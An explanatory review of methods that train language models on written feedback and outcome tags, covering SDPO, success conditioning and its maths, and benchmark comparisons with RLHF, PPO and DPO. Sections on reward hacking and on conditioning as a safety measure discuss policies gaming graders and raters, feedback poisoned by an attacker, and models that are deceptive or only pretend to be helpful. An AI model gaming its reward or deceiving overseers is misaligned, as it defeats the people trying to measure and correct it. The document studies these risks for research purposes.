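Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), from Hübotter and colleagues, uses written feedback to correct a response the model has already written. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. SDPO uses the same model for both roles and gives both the prompt, but only the teacher gets the feedback.

The method works as follows:

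1. The student writes a response, and the environment returns feedback, such as an error message or a failed test.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and feedback, then computes how likely it would have been to choose each token of the student's response.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position, without showing the student the feedback.

For a token that could come next, the advantage is

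A = log[π(token | x, c, earlier tokens) / π(token | x, earlier tokens)]

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 without the comment and 0.3 with it. Its advantage is ln(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1, so training makes the token less likely. If the comment doesn't change another token's probability, that token's advantage is zero. GRPO instead gives every token in a response the same advantage.

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n, and received the comment "Don't include n." A feedback-conditional policy would use this comment quite differently.

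| | Feedback-conditional policy | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees in training | The comment and the prompt | The prompt; only the teacher sees the comment |
| What it learns from this example | To write `range(1, n + 1)` | To make the `+ 1` less likely |
| What the operator adds at use | A positive comment | Nothing |

The feedback-conditional policy treats a comment as a description of the response to produce. If a user writes "Don't include n" about a function that includes n, training on this pair would teach the model to include n when told not to. The reviews in Luo and colleagues' experiments mostly described the response, which avoids this problem, but real users often write corrections as commands. A developer would need to rephrase those commands as descriptions, such as "The function includes n," before using them as conditions.

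SDPO can use the command directly because the teacher reads it after the attempt. Hübotter and colleagues describe this as treating feedback as a state (information about what happened) rather than as a goal. The drawback is that the correction becomes part of the model's default behaviour. The original function was reasonable, since most people would take "from 1 to n" to include n. If the comment came from one user with an unusual preference, SDPO would push the model towards that preference for everyone. A feedback-conditional policy could keep both versions and produce each in response to a different comment.

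The main coding experiment used Qwen3-8B and 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated responses. Part of the improvement came from the model's own solutions, which the teacher saw alongside error messages when the model had solved the same problem in another attempt from the same group. In a shorter run, accuracy was 39.9% with only the environment's output, 42.6% with only the model's own solutions and 48.3% with both.

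Part of the improvement came from judging each token separately. When the researchers averaged the advantages over each response, SDPO did worse but still beat GRPO. They also tested SDPO on science questions and tool use without written feedback, using successful attempts to correct failed ones. Across two models, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%, although GRPO did better on biology with both models.

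Training the model on its own mistakes also mattered. When the researchers instead had the teacher write new solutions and trained the student to imitate the successful ones, the student reached 42.7% on the coding problems, well below SDPO.

SDPO depends on the model understanding its feedback. It did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its advantage grew with model size. SDPO also needed a stable teacher. When the teacher changed freely along with the student, training eventually diverged and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. A teacher that followed the student slowly reached 49.3%, and one frozen at the start reached 48.8%.

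SDPO beat GRPO by 7.6 points on coding, while the feedback-conditional policy roughly matched its best GRPO baselines on maths and general reasoning. These results do not establish which method would do better with the same comments, because the studies used different models, tasks and feedback. GRPO also learned from program tests in the SDPO study and from a language model's scores in the other. Introspective X Training is even harder to compare, since its baseline was ordinary training on the same documents rather than GRPO.

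### Does removing the number prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a higher reward without doing better at the task the reward was meant to measure. For example, a solution with the wrong answer might score well because it looks careful to the grader.

Luo and colleagues argue that their method avoids this. Later in training, GPT-5-nano scored GRPO's responses higher than those of the feedback-conditional policy, although the two were about equally accurate. GRPO may therefore have learned to earn higher scores in ways that did not improve its answers. But the higher scores could also reflect clearer explanations, and GRPO's accuracy did not collapse. The result shows that the feedback-conditional policy optimized the score less strongly, but not whether it resists a commenter's mistakes.

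Written feedback probably would not stop a policy from exploiting a commenter's mistakes, even though no number enters the loss, because conditioning on praise favours whatever the commenter tends to praise. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a correct solution, which the commenter would praise 60% of the time, and a confident wrong one, which the commenter would praise 90% of the time. A policy that fitted this data perfectly would write the wrong solution 60% of the time when asked for praise, because 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. After an online round with the same commenter, the figure would rise to about 69%. A similar loop caused responses to shrink in Luo and colleagues' own experiment.

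The source of the feedback matters more than its format. SDPO's coding feedback comes from running the program, so it is harder to exploit than the opinion of a judge, which a model might persuade to overlook an error. Tests can still miss errors. Hübotter and colleagues trained with half of the tests and evaluated with the full set, so a program that passed the training tests could still fail the evaluation.

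Introspective X Training leaves less room for hacking because the documents and annotations are fixed before training, and the model cannot write new text to get higher ratings from the judge. It can still learn the judge's biases. Cui and colleagues suspect that their judge gave high ratings to conventional boilerplate code. If so, asking for "high" quality would partly mean asking for boilerplate.

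Written feedback also carries a risk that scores don't, because a mistaken comment can contain specific wrong instructions, while a mistaken score can only make a response more or less likely. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong, and that an attacker who controls the feedback can manipulate the policy. They recommend training dedicated models to write feedback and recording the source of each comment so that developers can decide how much to trust it.

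## Is conditioning on a good outcome equivalent to maximising reward?

In theory the two are equivalent, but only when the reward is the logarithm of the chance of a good rating, under a KL penalty with β = 1. A policy that perfectly imitates the responses rated "good" maximises this objective. RLHF usually maximises a different reward with a smaller β, so it can move much further from the reference policy. The tag also has to mark what the operator wants more of. If it marks a rare top score, conditioning on it can select responses that are worse on average.

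### The posterior as an optimal policy

Suppose the reference policy writes responses and a rater labels each one good or bad. Let p(good|x,y) be the chance that response y to prompt x earns the good label. This chance can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because raters disagree with one another. By Bayes' rule, the responses with the good label follow the distribution

π(y|x,good) = π_ref(y|x)·p(good|x,y) / p(good|x)

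where p(good|x) is the share of the reference policy's responses to x that earn the label. This distribution is the posterior. A model that fitted the tagged data perfectly would sample from it whenever the operator supplied the good tag.

Now take the RLHF objective, with log p(good|x,y) as the reward and β = 1. Every policy π satisfies

E[log p(good|x,y)] − KL(π‖π_ref) = log p(good|x) − KL(π‖π(·|x,good))

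The two terms on the left combine into the average of log[π_ref(y|x)·p(good|x,y)/π(y|x)]. By Bayes' rule, the numerator equals p(good|x)·π(y|x,good), and splitting the logarithm gives the right-hand side. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero if π is the posterior and lowers the total otherwise, so the posterior is the best policy. Luo and colleagues prove the same result with a positive comment in place of the good label.

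For a general reward r, the best policy under the RLHF objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Setting r = log p(good|x,y) and β = 1 turns the exponential into p(good|x,y), which gives the posterior again.

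With the logarithm, raising the chance of a good rating from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, because each change doubles the chance. If the reward were the chance itself, the second change would increase it twice as much as the first.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has four possible replies to the complaint about the late parcel, ranging from a brush-off (reply 1) to an apology with a refund (reply 4). The replies that people like best are the ones it writes least often.

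| Reply | Reference probability | Chance of a good rating | After one round of conditioning | After two rounds | RLHF, reward p, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.241 | 0.086 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.361 | 0.324 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.289 | 0.415 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.450 |
| Expected rate of good ratings | 0.415 | | 0.558 | 0.668 | 0.828 |

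The first round multiplies each reply's probability by its chance of a good rating and divides by 0.415, the overall rate of good ratings. Reply 4's probability therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.05 × 0.9/0.415, or 0.108. In the second round, the conditioned policy writes new replies, the rater labels them, and the model again learns to imitate the good ones.

Each round multiplies the policy by p(good|x,y) again, so after k rounds it is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·p(good|x,y)^k. Since p^k = exp(k·log p), this is the general formula with reward log p and β = 1/k. Two rounds match RLHF on that reward at β = 0.5, and ten rounds match it at β = 0.1, which gives a rate of 0.849. Quark's repeated rounds do not follow this rule exactly, because the score needed for its top tag keeps rising.

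The last column of the table shows RLHF with p as the reward instead of log p. It reaches 0.828, which conditioning passes only in its seventh round. Which method is stronger depends on β, because with β = 1 the same RLHF reward would reach only 0.478, less than a single round of conditioning. A developer can choose β in RLHF, but the strength of one round of conditioning depends entirely on the ratings.

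### From the formula to a trained model

Tagged training and reinforcement learning can produce different models even when they share this target. Maximum likelihood on the good responses minimises KL(posterior‖π), while reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖posterior). Both divergences are zero when π equals the posterior, so the order of the arguments matters only when the model cannot match the posterior exactly, which is usually the case.

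KL(posterior‖π) grows large if the model gives very little probability to some kind of good response. Training to minimise it spreads probability widely, and some of that probability may fall on poor responses. KL(π‖posterior) grows large if the model writes responses that the posterior makes unlikely, but it can stay small even if the model drops whole categories of good response. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) uses this difference to explain mode collapse, in which a model trained with reinforcement learning finds one way to earn high reward and stops producing others.

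Suppose a task has a checkable answer, and p(good|x,y) is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. The posterior then contains only correct answers, so, as Luo and colleagues point out, it maximises accuracy even without a KL penalty. One round of perfect conditioning would therefore produce a model that always solved problems it had previously solved once in a thousand attempts. No real model improves this much, because it would have to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones before they were checked, a difficulty the formula leaves out. Luo and colleagues' model still failed most of its maths problems after the offline stage.

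Without the KL penalty, the posterior is only one of many optimal policies. It keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as before conditioning, but a policy that always gave the same correct answer in the same words would earn the same reward. Conditioning therefore matches reinforcement learning less closely in reasoning runs that omit the penalty.

### What success conditioning optimises

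Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives a second account of the same policy. Success conditioning means imitating what a policy did in the attempts that succeeded. The analysis covers both decision transformers that condition on success and rejection sampling without tags. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the two methods give the same policy, because responses tagged bad do not affect π(y|x,good), so any benefit from keeping bad examples must come from how a real model generalises.

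Treating a whole response as a single action, Russo's result is that the posterior solves this problem:

maximise E[p(good|x,y)] subject to χ²(π‖π_ref) ≤ I

The objective here is the success rate, without a logarithm. The χ² divergence is the average, over the reference policy's responses, of (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)². The limit I, which Russo calls action-influence, is the variance of p(good|x,y) under the reference policy divided by the square of its mean. It measures how much the choice of response affects the chance of success. For policies that make a series of choices, the objective becomes a first-order estimate of the improvement, and the constraint adds up the divergence over the states that successful attempts visit.

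This is a trust-region problem, in which the goal is to find the best policy within a fixed divergence of the old one. PPO descends from trust-region methods, but developers using it have to choose how far the policy may move, whereas in success conditioning the data determine that limit.

Russo also proves that the relative improvement, the χ² divergence and the action-influence are equal. In the parcel example, the variance is 0.0593 and the mean is 0.415, so the action-influence is 0.0593/0.415², or 0.344. The success rate rises by 34.4%, from 0.415 to 0.558. In the second round, the replies differ less in quality relative to their average, so the increase is smaller, at 19.8%.

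Exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, because a variance cannot be negative. When it fails, it typically does so by changing almost nothing. Russo illustrates this with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which the original policy chooses equally often. After conditioning on success, the policy chooses the worse option 49.5% of the time and the better one 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better option would give 50.5%, so one round closes only 1% of the gap.

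A developer can detect this failure without new samples or ratings, because the χ² divergence indicates the size of the improvement and requires only the probabilities that the old and new models assign. However, Russo leaves open how well this works in large training runs, where the fit is imperfect.

The method is especially limited in how far it can raise the probability of rare responses. One round can multiply a response's probability by at most 1/p(good|x), which is 2.4 in the parcel example, while RLHF at β = 0.1 multiplied the probability of reply 4 by nine. More generally, Russo compares the most probability a policy can put on a response that had probability δ under different fixed limits. This maximum shrinks in proportion to √δ under a χ² limit, but only in proportion to 1/log(1/δ) under a limit on KL(π‖π_ref). For a one-in-a-million response, these are 0.001 and 0.07, before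 constant factors.

Russo's analysis also connects success conditioning to ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer samples responses, keeps the successful ones, takes one gradient step towards imitating them, and samples again. Each step points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. The methods differ when the developer takes many steps on the same batch, because the model then moves towards the posterior of the policy that generated the batch.

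Russo shows that an imperfectly trained model's success rate differs from that of exact conditioning by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the excess training loss summed over a whole response. This simple form holds for text because adding a token to a response has no random consequences. If Δ is 0.02, the success rates differ by at most 0.1. But a response can run to thousands of tokens, and once Δ reaches 2, the bound is 1 and no longer limits the difference.

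### Does repetition reach the best policy?

Russo left open whether repeated success conditioning converges. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) prove that it does under mild conditions, with the success rate approaching that of the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took.

They also bound the number of rounds this takes. For a single choice, such as a whole response, the bound for getting within ε of the best rate grows in proportion to log(1/ε). In the parcel example, where the limit is 0.9, the bound guarantees a rate of 0.89 within 65 rounds, and direct calculation shows that it takes 28. The bound gets worse as the second-best response approaches the best one in quality. A second bound avoids this problem but grows in proportion to 1/ε.

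The guarantee is much weaker for long decision processes in which later rewards count for less. The number of rounds is at most proportional to 1/ε^p, where the exponent p depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. Brun and Sun acknowledge that these rates are slow compared with standard planning methods, although convergence may be faster on typical problems. They see some advantage in this, since slow convergence avoids sudden changes in behaviour.

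A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability, so the restriction to actions that the original policy sometimes took excludes almost no responses. But the second bound also grows with log(1/D), where D is the original probability of the best responses. If D were 10⁻²⁰, the bound would allow about 4,600 rounds to get within 0.01. Brun and Sun also assume exact updates, whereas a real training run can imitate only the responses that turn up in its samples, so the model might never make progress towards such an unlikely response.

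### Asking for extreme scores

Conditioning is guaranteed not to make the event in the tag less likely. If the tag means "good" and the operator wants more good ratings, that guarantee covers the operator's goal. But when outcomes have numerical scores, making the tagged event more likely may not raise the expected score.

Suppose a model writes two wedding toasts equally often. Toast A is pleasant and always scores 7. Toast B contains a risky joke. Half the raters give it 10 and half give it 2, so it averages 6. Only toast B ever scores 10, so a model conditioned on a score of 10 always writes B.

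| Condition | Share of toast A | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6.50 |
| "Good", assigned with probability score/10 | 54% | 6.54 |
| Score of 7 or more | 67% | 6.67 |
| Score of 10 | 0% | 6.00 |

This is consistent with the derivation. Conditioning on 10 maximises the log-probability of scoring 10, and toast B is more likely to get that score. RLHF normally maximises the average score, which is higher for toast A.

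The second row uses a method Russo proposes for keeping the two goals aligned. It turns each score into a random good or bad label, with the chance of "good" proportional to the score. A higher chance of the good label then always means a higher average score, so the guarantee applies again. The improvement is small, though, and the threshold of 7 does better here because it separates the toasts more sharply.

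Russo finds the same pattern in a simulation with 100 options. One option reliably scores around 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often score near 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds beat the random labels because the reliable option nearly always passes. Very high thresholds favour the erratic options, and performance falls below that of the original policy.

Earlier work on return-conditioned agents had identified the conditions for avoiding this problem. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that an agent will come close to the score it is asked for if three conditions hold:

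- The requested score occurs in the data with at least some probability α from every starting point.
- The same action in the same situation nearly always has the same result, with exceptions at most a fraction ε of the time.
- The target falls by the amount of each reward as the agent receives it.

The shortfall is then at most ε(1/α + 2)H², where H is the number of steps. For a response with one final score, H is 1 and the third condition holds automatically. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.04 when half the data has the requested score and 0.22 when only 5% does. Requesting a rare score is therefore riskier, even when the ratings are nearly consistent.

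One of their counterexamples resembles the toasts. With ε set to 0.1, one action always gives a reward of 0.9, while the other gives 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0. Conditioning on a reward of 1 always selects the second action, whose average reward is 0.1.

In another example, the better action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while the worse action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Conditioning on success chooses each action half the time, so the success rate is 0.5, although always choosing the better action would give 0.9. Brandfonbrener and colleagues treat both examples as failures, but Russo's analysis suggests different remedies. The first agent needs a different target, while the second has already raised its success rate from 0.18 and would reach 0.82 with another round of conditioning.

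An operator can also ask for a score that the data does not contain. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that an agent's actual score followed the requested one up to about the maximum in the dataset and dropped sharply for requests above that. How badly the agents failed depended on the data and the network architecture. This failure comes from extrapolation, since the model has no examples of such scores to imitate, and it can occur even when every action has a predictable result.

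For language models, randomness comes mainly from raters who disagree, or from the outside world when the model uses tools. A fixed reward model removes the randomness from raters by always giving the same text the same score. Extrapolation is harder to rule out because the coverage condition applies to every starting point, which for a language model means every prompt. A dataset may contain thousands of responses rated 10, but if they all answer easy questions, asking for a 10 on a hard question still requires extrapolation.

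### Is conditioning a safer way to train a model?

The safety argument for outcome conditioning is that the model learns what text with each score looks like, whereas RLHF teaches it to steer its text towards high scores, including those that come from raters' mistakes. An operator who asks for a score that ordinary responses often earn should therefore mostly get ordinary responses of that quality.

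Conditioning also preserves more variety. In the parcel example, replies 1 and 2 keep 60% of the probability after one round of conditioning but only 5% under RLHF. The extra variety is a drawback if those replies are bad, but it helps when a user wants several options.

Hubinger and colleagues compare this use of a decision transformer to a quantiliser, a system that samples from the better part of its ordinary behaviour instead of searching for the best possible action. This limits the damage from flawed ratings, because asking for a score in the top tenth can make any response at most ten times as likely. If a response that fools the raters originally had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, its chance would rise to at most one in 100,000.

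More broadly, they think a pretrained language model is plausibly a predictor of text, and that prediction is a much simpler goal for training to instil than satisfying human preferences. They therefore expect prediction to carry less risk of producing a deceptive model, one that has another goal and behaves well in training only to serve it. If the model remains a predictor, people can use it safely by choosing carefully what it predicts, such as the work of trustworthy human researchers.

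However, RLHF may be a form of conditioning too. Under what Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, the trained model is still a predictor, with a condition built into its weights. The formula for the best policy supports the idea. In the parcel example, the policy from RLHF at β = 0.1 is exactly the posterior for a much stricter rater, who approves of reply 4 always, reply 3 only 37% of the time, reply 2 about 2% of the time and reply 1 less than 0.1% of the time. If both methods reached their targets, RLHF would differ from conditioning only in how strict the condition was.

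Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. A pretrained model must be able to predict people who plan and pursue goals, and RLHF might repurpose that ability to make the model pursue reward itself. A prompt also gives the model its condition directly, whereas RLHF must store the condition in the weights. If the condition is complicated, RLHF might instead produce a model that has its own goal and works out what earns reward, because such a model could be simpler.

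The evidence Hubinger and colleagues discuss does not settle the matter. Mode collapse counts against the hypothesis, because a policy that matched the formula would keep more of the original model's variety. A KL penalty should in theory help, but they cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which found that an explicit penalty gave no more true reward than stopping training at the same divergence. They note, however, that this experiment measured reward, whereas the hypothesis is about how the model generalises.

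Even if RLHF produces a conditioned predictor, its developers may not know what the condition is. A reward for helpfulness could lead the model to predict a very helpful AI or an AI that is pretending to be helpful, and both would score well in training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the condition clearer by asking people for the probability that a response has some definite property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, as in the derivation above. If that isn't possible, they recommend at least a bounded reward, which limits how far the policy can move.

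Outcome conditioning has the same ambiguity, because a tag such as "Rated 5 of 5" shows that someone approved of a response but not why. As with written praise, conditioning on a higher rating also produces more of whatever the raters wrongly reward. Hubinger and colleagues warn that decision transformers can be more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used carelessly, because a user can request a score far above any in the data.

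The argument is also weaker for methods that train a model on its own samples, as Quark and the feedback-conditional policy's online stage do. Hubinger and colleagues are fairly comfortable with fine-tuning that resembles pretraining, but they doubt that a model trained on its own outputs will remain a predictor of human text. They expect fine-tuning on outputs selected for high reward to be essentially a reinforcement learning update, which fits Russo's result about REINFORCE. The safety case is therefore strongest when the tags are on human-written text, as in Korbak and colleagues' pretraining experiments, and the requested scores are ones that such text commonly earns.

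## Are the responses better than those of RLHF-style training?

Conditioned models have matched RLHF-style baselines on open-ended tasks such as chat and summarisation, and some have beaten them. However, the largest leads come from comparisons that also changed the base model, the training data or the length of the responses. In the comparison that kept most of these the same, the conditioned model did better on one of four benchmarks.

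The main comparisons below are also old. They date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest conditioned model had 70 billion parameters, so they don't establish how conditioning would compare with RLHF-style training on a frontier model of 2026. The feedback-conditional policy nearly tied with GRPO in a more recent comparison, but that one used maths and reasoning questions with correct answers.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

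Suppose a conditioned model beats an RLHF model 60% of the time at replying to complaints. Conditioning might be the reason, but so might a stronger base model or longer replies. A fair comparison holds five things equal:

- the base model, including any fine-tuning before the stage under test
- the data, meaning the prompts, the responses and the ratings
- the judge, who should not know which model wrote which response and should have no connection to the training reward
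- the length of the responses, or a score that corrects for it
- the compute, or the distance that each policy moves from the reference policy

Length affects these comparisons because judges often favor longer responses. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *SteerLM* that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer responses with more distinct words. AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of responses, therefore has a length-controlled win rate as well as a raw one.

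When comparing methods, it matters how far each one moves the model from its starting point, because one method can beat another simply by optimising harder. As the parcel example showed, how far RLHF moves the model depends on β. Conditioning can also move a model a long way. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and produced text with very high perplexity. The paper's own method, which also conditions on feedback, stayed close to the starting model and had about the same perplexity as DPO.

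A judge related to the training reward inflates results because training selects for the reward's mistakes along with real quality. Suppose a reward model adds one point to any reply with a bulleted list, and the conditioned model learns to write lists but the baseline doesn't. If both models' replies are worth 6, an independent judge would score them equally, but a judge with the reward model's bias would give the conditioned model a 7 and make it appear better.

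Training both models on the same reward doesn't remove the problem, since the method that optimises the reward harder also picks up more of its bias. Even without a reward model, a policy that imitates GPT-4's responses may acquire habits that GPT-4 rates highly as a judge. Independent judges can reveal such bias, so the human ratings of Quark were a better check than its reward classifier.

### The same feedback, judged by people

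*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) used hired human judges to compare conditioning with PPO. Its method puts two responses to the same prompt into one training sequence, with a phrase such as "Bad:" before the worse one and "Good:" before the better one, so the model learns to write the better response with the worse one in its context. When using the model, the operator supplies only the prompt and the "Good:" phrase.

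The training loss leaves out the feedback phrases, so the model learns to write responses rather than ratings. Two responses to one prompt are often similar, so the model could copy most of the first into the second. To discourage this, the researchers hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random.

The experiments used three collections of human comparisons and base models that included the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The baselines were supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses, PPO, and ordinary outcome conditioning, which puts one tag before one response. Each baseline's settings were tuned, and 75 labellers then compared pairs of responses, choosing one or declaring a tie.

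| Baseline | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Summaries: baseline preferred | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Dialogue: baseline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.4% | 19.1% |
| Outcome conditioning | 42.3% | 29.6% | 36.8% | 22.1% |
| PPO | 45.3% | 30.8% | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Excluding ties, Chain of Hindsight beat PPO about 60% of the time on both tasks. It beat ordinary outcome conditioning, which uses a single tag, by similar margins, which suggests that outcome conditioning did about as well as PPO. PPO scored slightly higher than outcome conditioning on an automatic measure of summary quality. Chain of Hindsight's advantage therefore seems to come from showing the model two responses together rather than from conditioning in general.

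The wording of the feedback mattered less. A version that used only "Good" and "Bad" as feedback still beat PPO, by 42.4% to 32.1%, and labellers rated it equal to the full version in about three-quarters of comparisons between the two.

The votes were not corrected for length, which could have affected the results for summaries. Chain of Hindsight's lead over PPO was largest on coverage of the original post, at 20 points, and smallest on accuracy, at 7. Longer summaries could explain this pattern because they have room to cover more, but so could better selection of details.

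The dialogue test was also somewhat artificial. Liu and colleagues replaced the assistant's turns in existing conversations instead of having people chat with the models, so the user's later messages were reactions to the original responses. The method also needed a large enough model, and at the smallest sizes it did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning.

### When the data change along with the method

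SteerLM conditions on several ratings at once, such as quality, humour and toxicity. Dong and colleagues trained a predictor of these attributes on human ratings and used it to label whole datasets. They fine-tuned a language model on all the responses, each preceded by its attributes. The language model then generated new responses conditioned on the highest quality rating, the predictor labelled them, and they trained the language model on these responses too.

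The SteerLM paper compared a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model with ChatGPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, on 80 prompts. GPT-4 gave SteerLM's responses a total score 4.2% higher. Twelve volunteers, who did not know which model had written each response, also preferred SteerLM, with ratings that imply a win rate of 59%, but the 95% intervals of the two ratings overlapped widely.

SteerLM and ChatGPT were given the same prompts, but little else about the comparison was equal. They had different base models and training data, and SteerLM's responses averaged 1,906 characters to ChatGPT's 1,193. The SteerLM paper also reports a test that better isolates the effect of conditioning, though it compares conditioning with supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF. With the same 43-billion-parameter base model and dataset, adding human-rated attributes raised the score from 79.7% to 96.2%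 of ChatGPT's.

Training with attributes on only the 3,400 best-rated samples preserved the gain, with a score of 98.1%, slightly above the result for the full dataset. Replacing the human labels with the predictor's raised the score further, to 102.7%, perhaps because the predictor's labels were more consistent than those from a crowd of raters.

*HelpSteer* (2023) came closer to a fair test by training SteerLM, PPO and DPO on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. SteerLM scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions graded by GPT-4. PPO scored 7.21, and the better of two DPO models scored 6.98. In blind human comparisons, SteerLM beat PPO 62.9% of the time.

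The feedback differed, though. SteerLM learned from Open Assistant, a public set of rated conversations, and from HelpSteer, a new set of 37,000 responses with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. PPO learned from an older set of pairwise preferences. When the researchers removed the HelpSteer ratings from SteerLM, most of its advantage disappeared:

| Model | Feedback | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Average length in characters |
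|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | Open Assistant and HelpSteer | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 |
| SteerLM | Open Assistant | 6.90 | 0.539 | 825 |
| DPO | Open Assistant | 6.98 | 0.502 | 835 |
| PPO | Older preference set | 7.21 | 0.504 | 832 |

When trained on Open Assistant alone, SteerLM and DPO had nearly the same MT-Bench score and response length, so most of SteerLM's lead in helpfulness seems to come from the new ratings or the longer responses that came with them. Even without the new ratings, SteerLM scored higher than DPO on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives more probability to true answers than to false ones. The PPO run took five times as much compute as SteerLM.

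*OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used an even simpler tag, the source of the data. It started from about 70,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users, about 6,000 from GPT-4 and the rest from the weaker GPT-3.5. Each training conversation carried a label for its source, and the operator supplied the GPT-4 label when running the trained model.

OpenChat also gives GPT-4 conversations a reward of 1 and GPT-3.5 conversations a lower reward. It uses the tagged data, rather than the starting model, as the reference policy. Because every response with a given tag earns the same reward, the reward cancels out of the formula for the best policy. A perfectly fitted model given the GPT-4 tag would therefore just imitate the GPT-4 conversations. In practice, the reward still matters because it gives those conversations more weight in the training loss.

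The resulting 13-billion-parameter model had an average win rate of 77.3% across three benchmarks, compared with 74.4% for Llama 2 Chat, which was trained from the same base model with RLHF. It led by 8.4 points on AlpacaEval and 2.2 on MT-Bench, and trailed by 1.9 on the 80 prompts that SteerLM had used.

Again, the data could explain OpenChat's lead. OpenChat imitated GPT-4, and the judges in the main results were GPT-4 models, which may have favoured responses like their own. The researchers recognised this risk and also tried GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 as judges. WizardLM, which used the same base model but different data, and neither RLHF nor source tags, averaged 74.3%, almost level with Llama 2 Chat. But Vicuna, which used ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of shared conversations as OpenChat, averaged only 54.4%. This suggests that the tags and weights helped, though the two datasets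 may not have been identical.

### Three methods with one reward model

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), some of whom had worked on SteerLM, came closest to a fair comparison in *HelpSteer2*. They used PPO, DPO and a new version of SteerLM to train models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. All three methods used a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs of responses with human ratings. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on the chat benchmarks.

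The new version, SteerLM 2.0, trains the model directly to match the posterior from the theory of outcome conditioning, with a set of attribute ratings in place of the good label. For each prompt, the model writes ten responses. The algorithm calculates what share of the ten responses' total probability each one should have under the posterior, and compares it with the share the model currently gives it. If a response should have 30% but has only 10%, training makes it more likely. At generation time, the researchers asked for the highest rating, 4, on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but only 2 on complexity and verbosity, because asking for 4 on those as well had given worse responses.

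The table shows the final version of each method. "Start" is the fine-tuned model from which PPO and DPO began.

| Benchmark | Start | PPO | DPO | SteerLM 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.96 | 8.13 | 8.09 | 8.28 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.603 | 0.563 | 0.633 | 0.591 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 32.9% | 33.2% | 29.2% | 29.9% |
| Arena-Hard | 39.6 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 39.1 |
| Average length in characters | 1,514 | 1,497 | 1,492 | 1,472 |

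Each method led on at least one benchmark, and DPO led on two. SteerLM 2.0 improved on the starting model only on MT-Bench, and its lead there may be partly due to selection, because the researchers also used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of a model to keep. Many of the other differences are within or close to the margin of error, which was about 1.4 points (one standard error) on AlpacaEval and a little over 2 points (a 95% interval) on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

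Wang and colleagues suggest that SteerLM 2.0 did well on MT-Bench because the benchmark's prompts contain several requirements, and comparing ten similar responses teaches a model which small mistakes to avoid. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

The responses were almost equal in length, so length can't explain the results. Compute differed more, as SteerLM 2.0 sampled 400,000 responses over two rounds, DPO sampled 200,000, and PPO sampled only about 8,000 (64 steps of 128). A longer PPO run might have changed the model more, making its responses better or worse.

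### Adding scores to preference pairs

Conditioning can also supplement an RLHF-style method instead of replacing it. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a condition to DPO. Like HIR, it relabels data so that a model can learn from its weaker responses.

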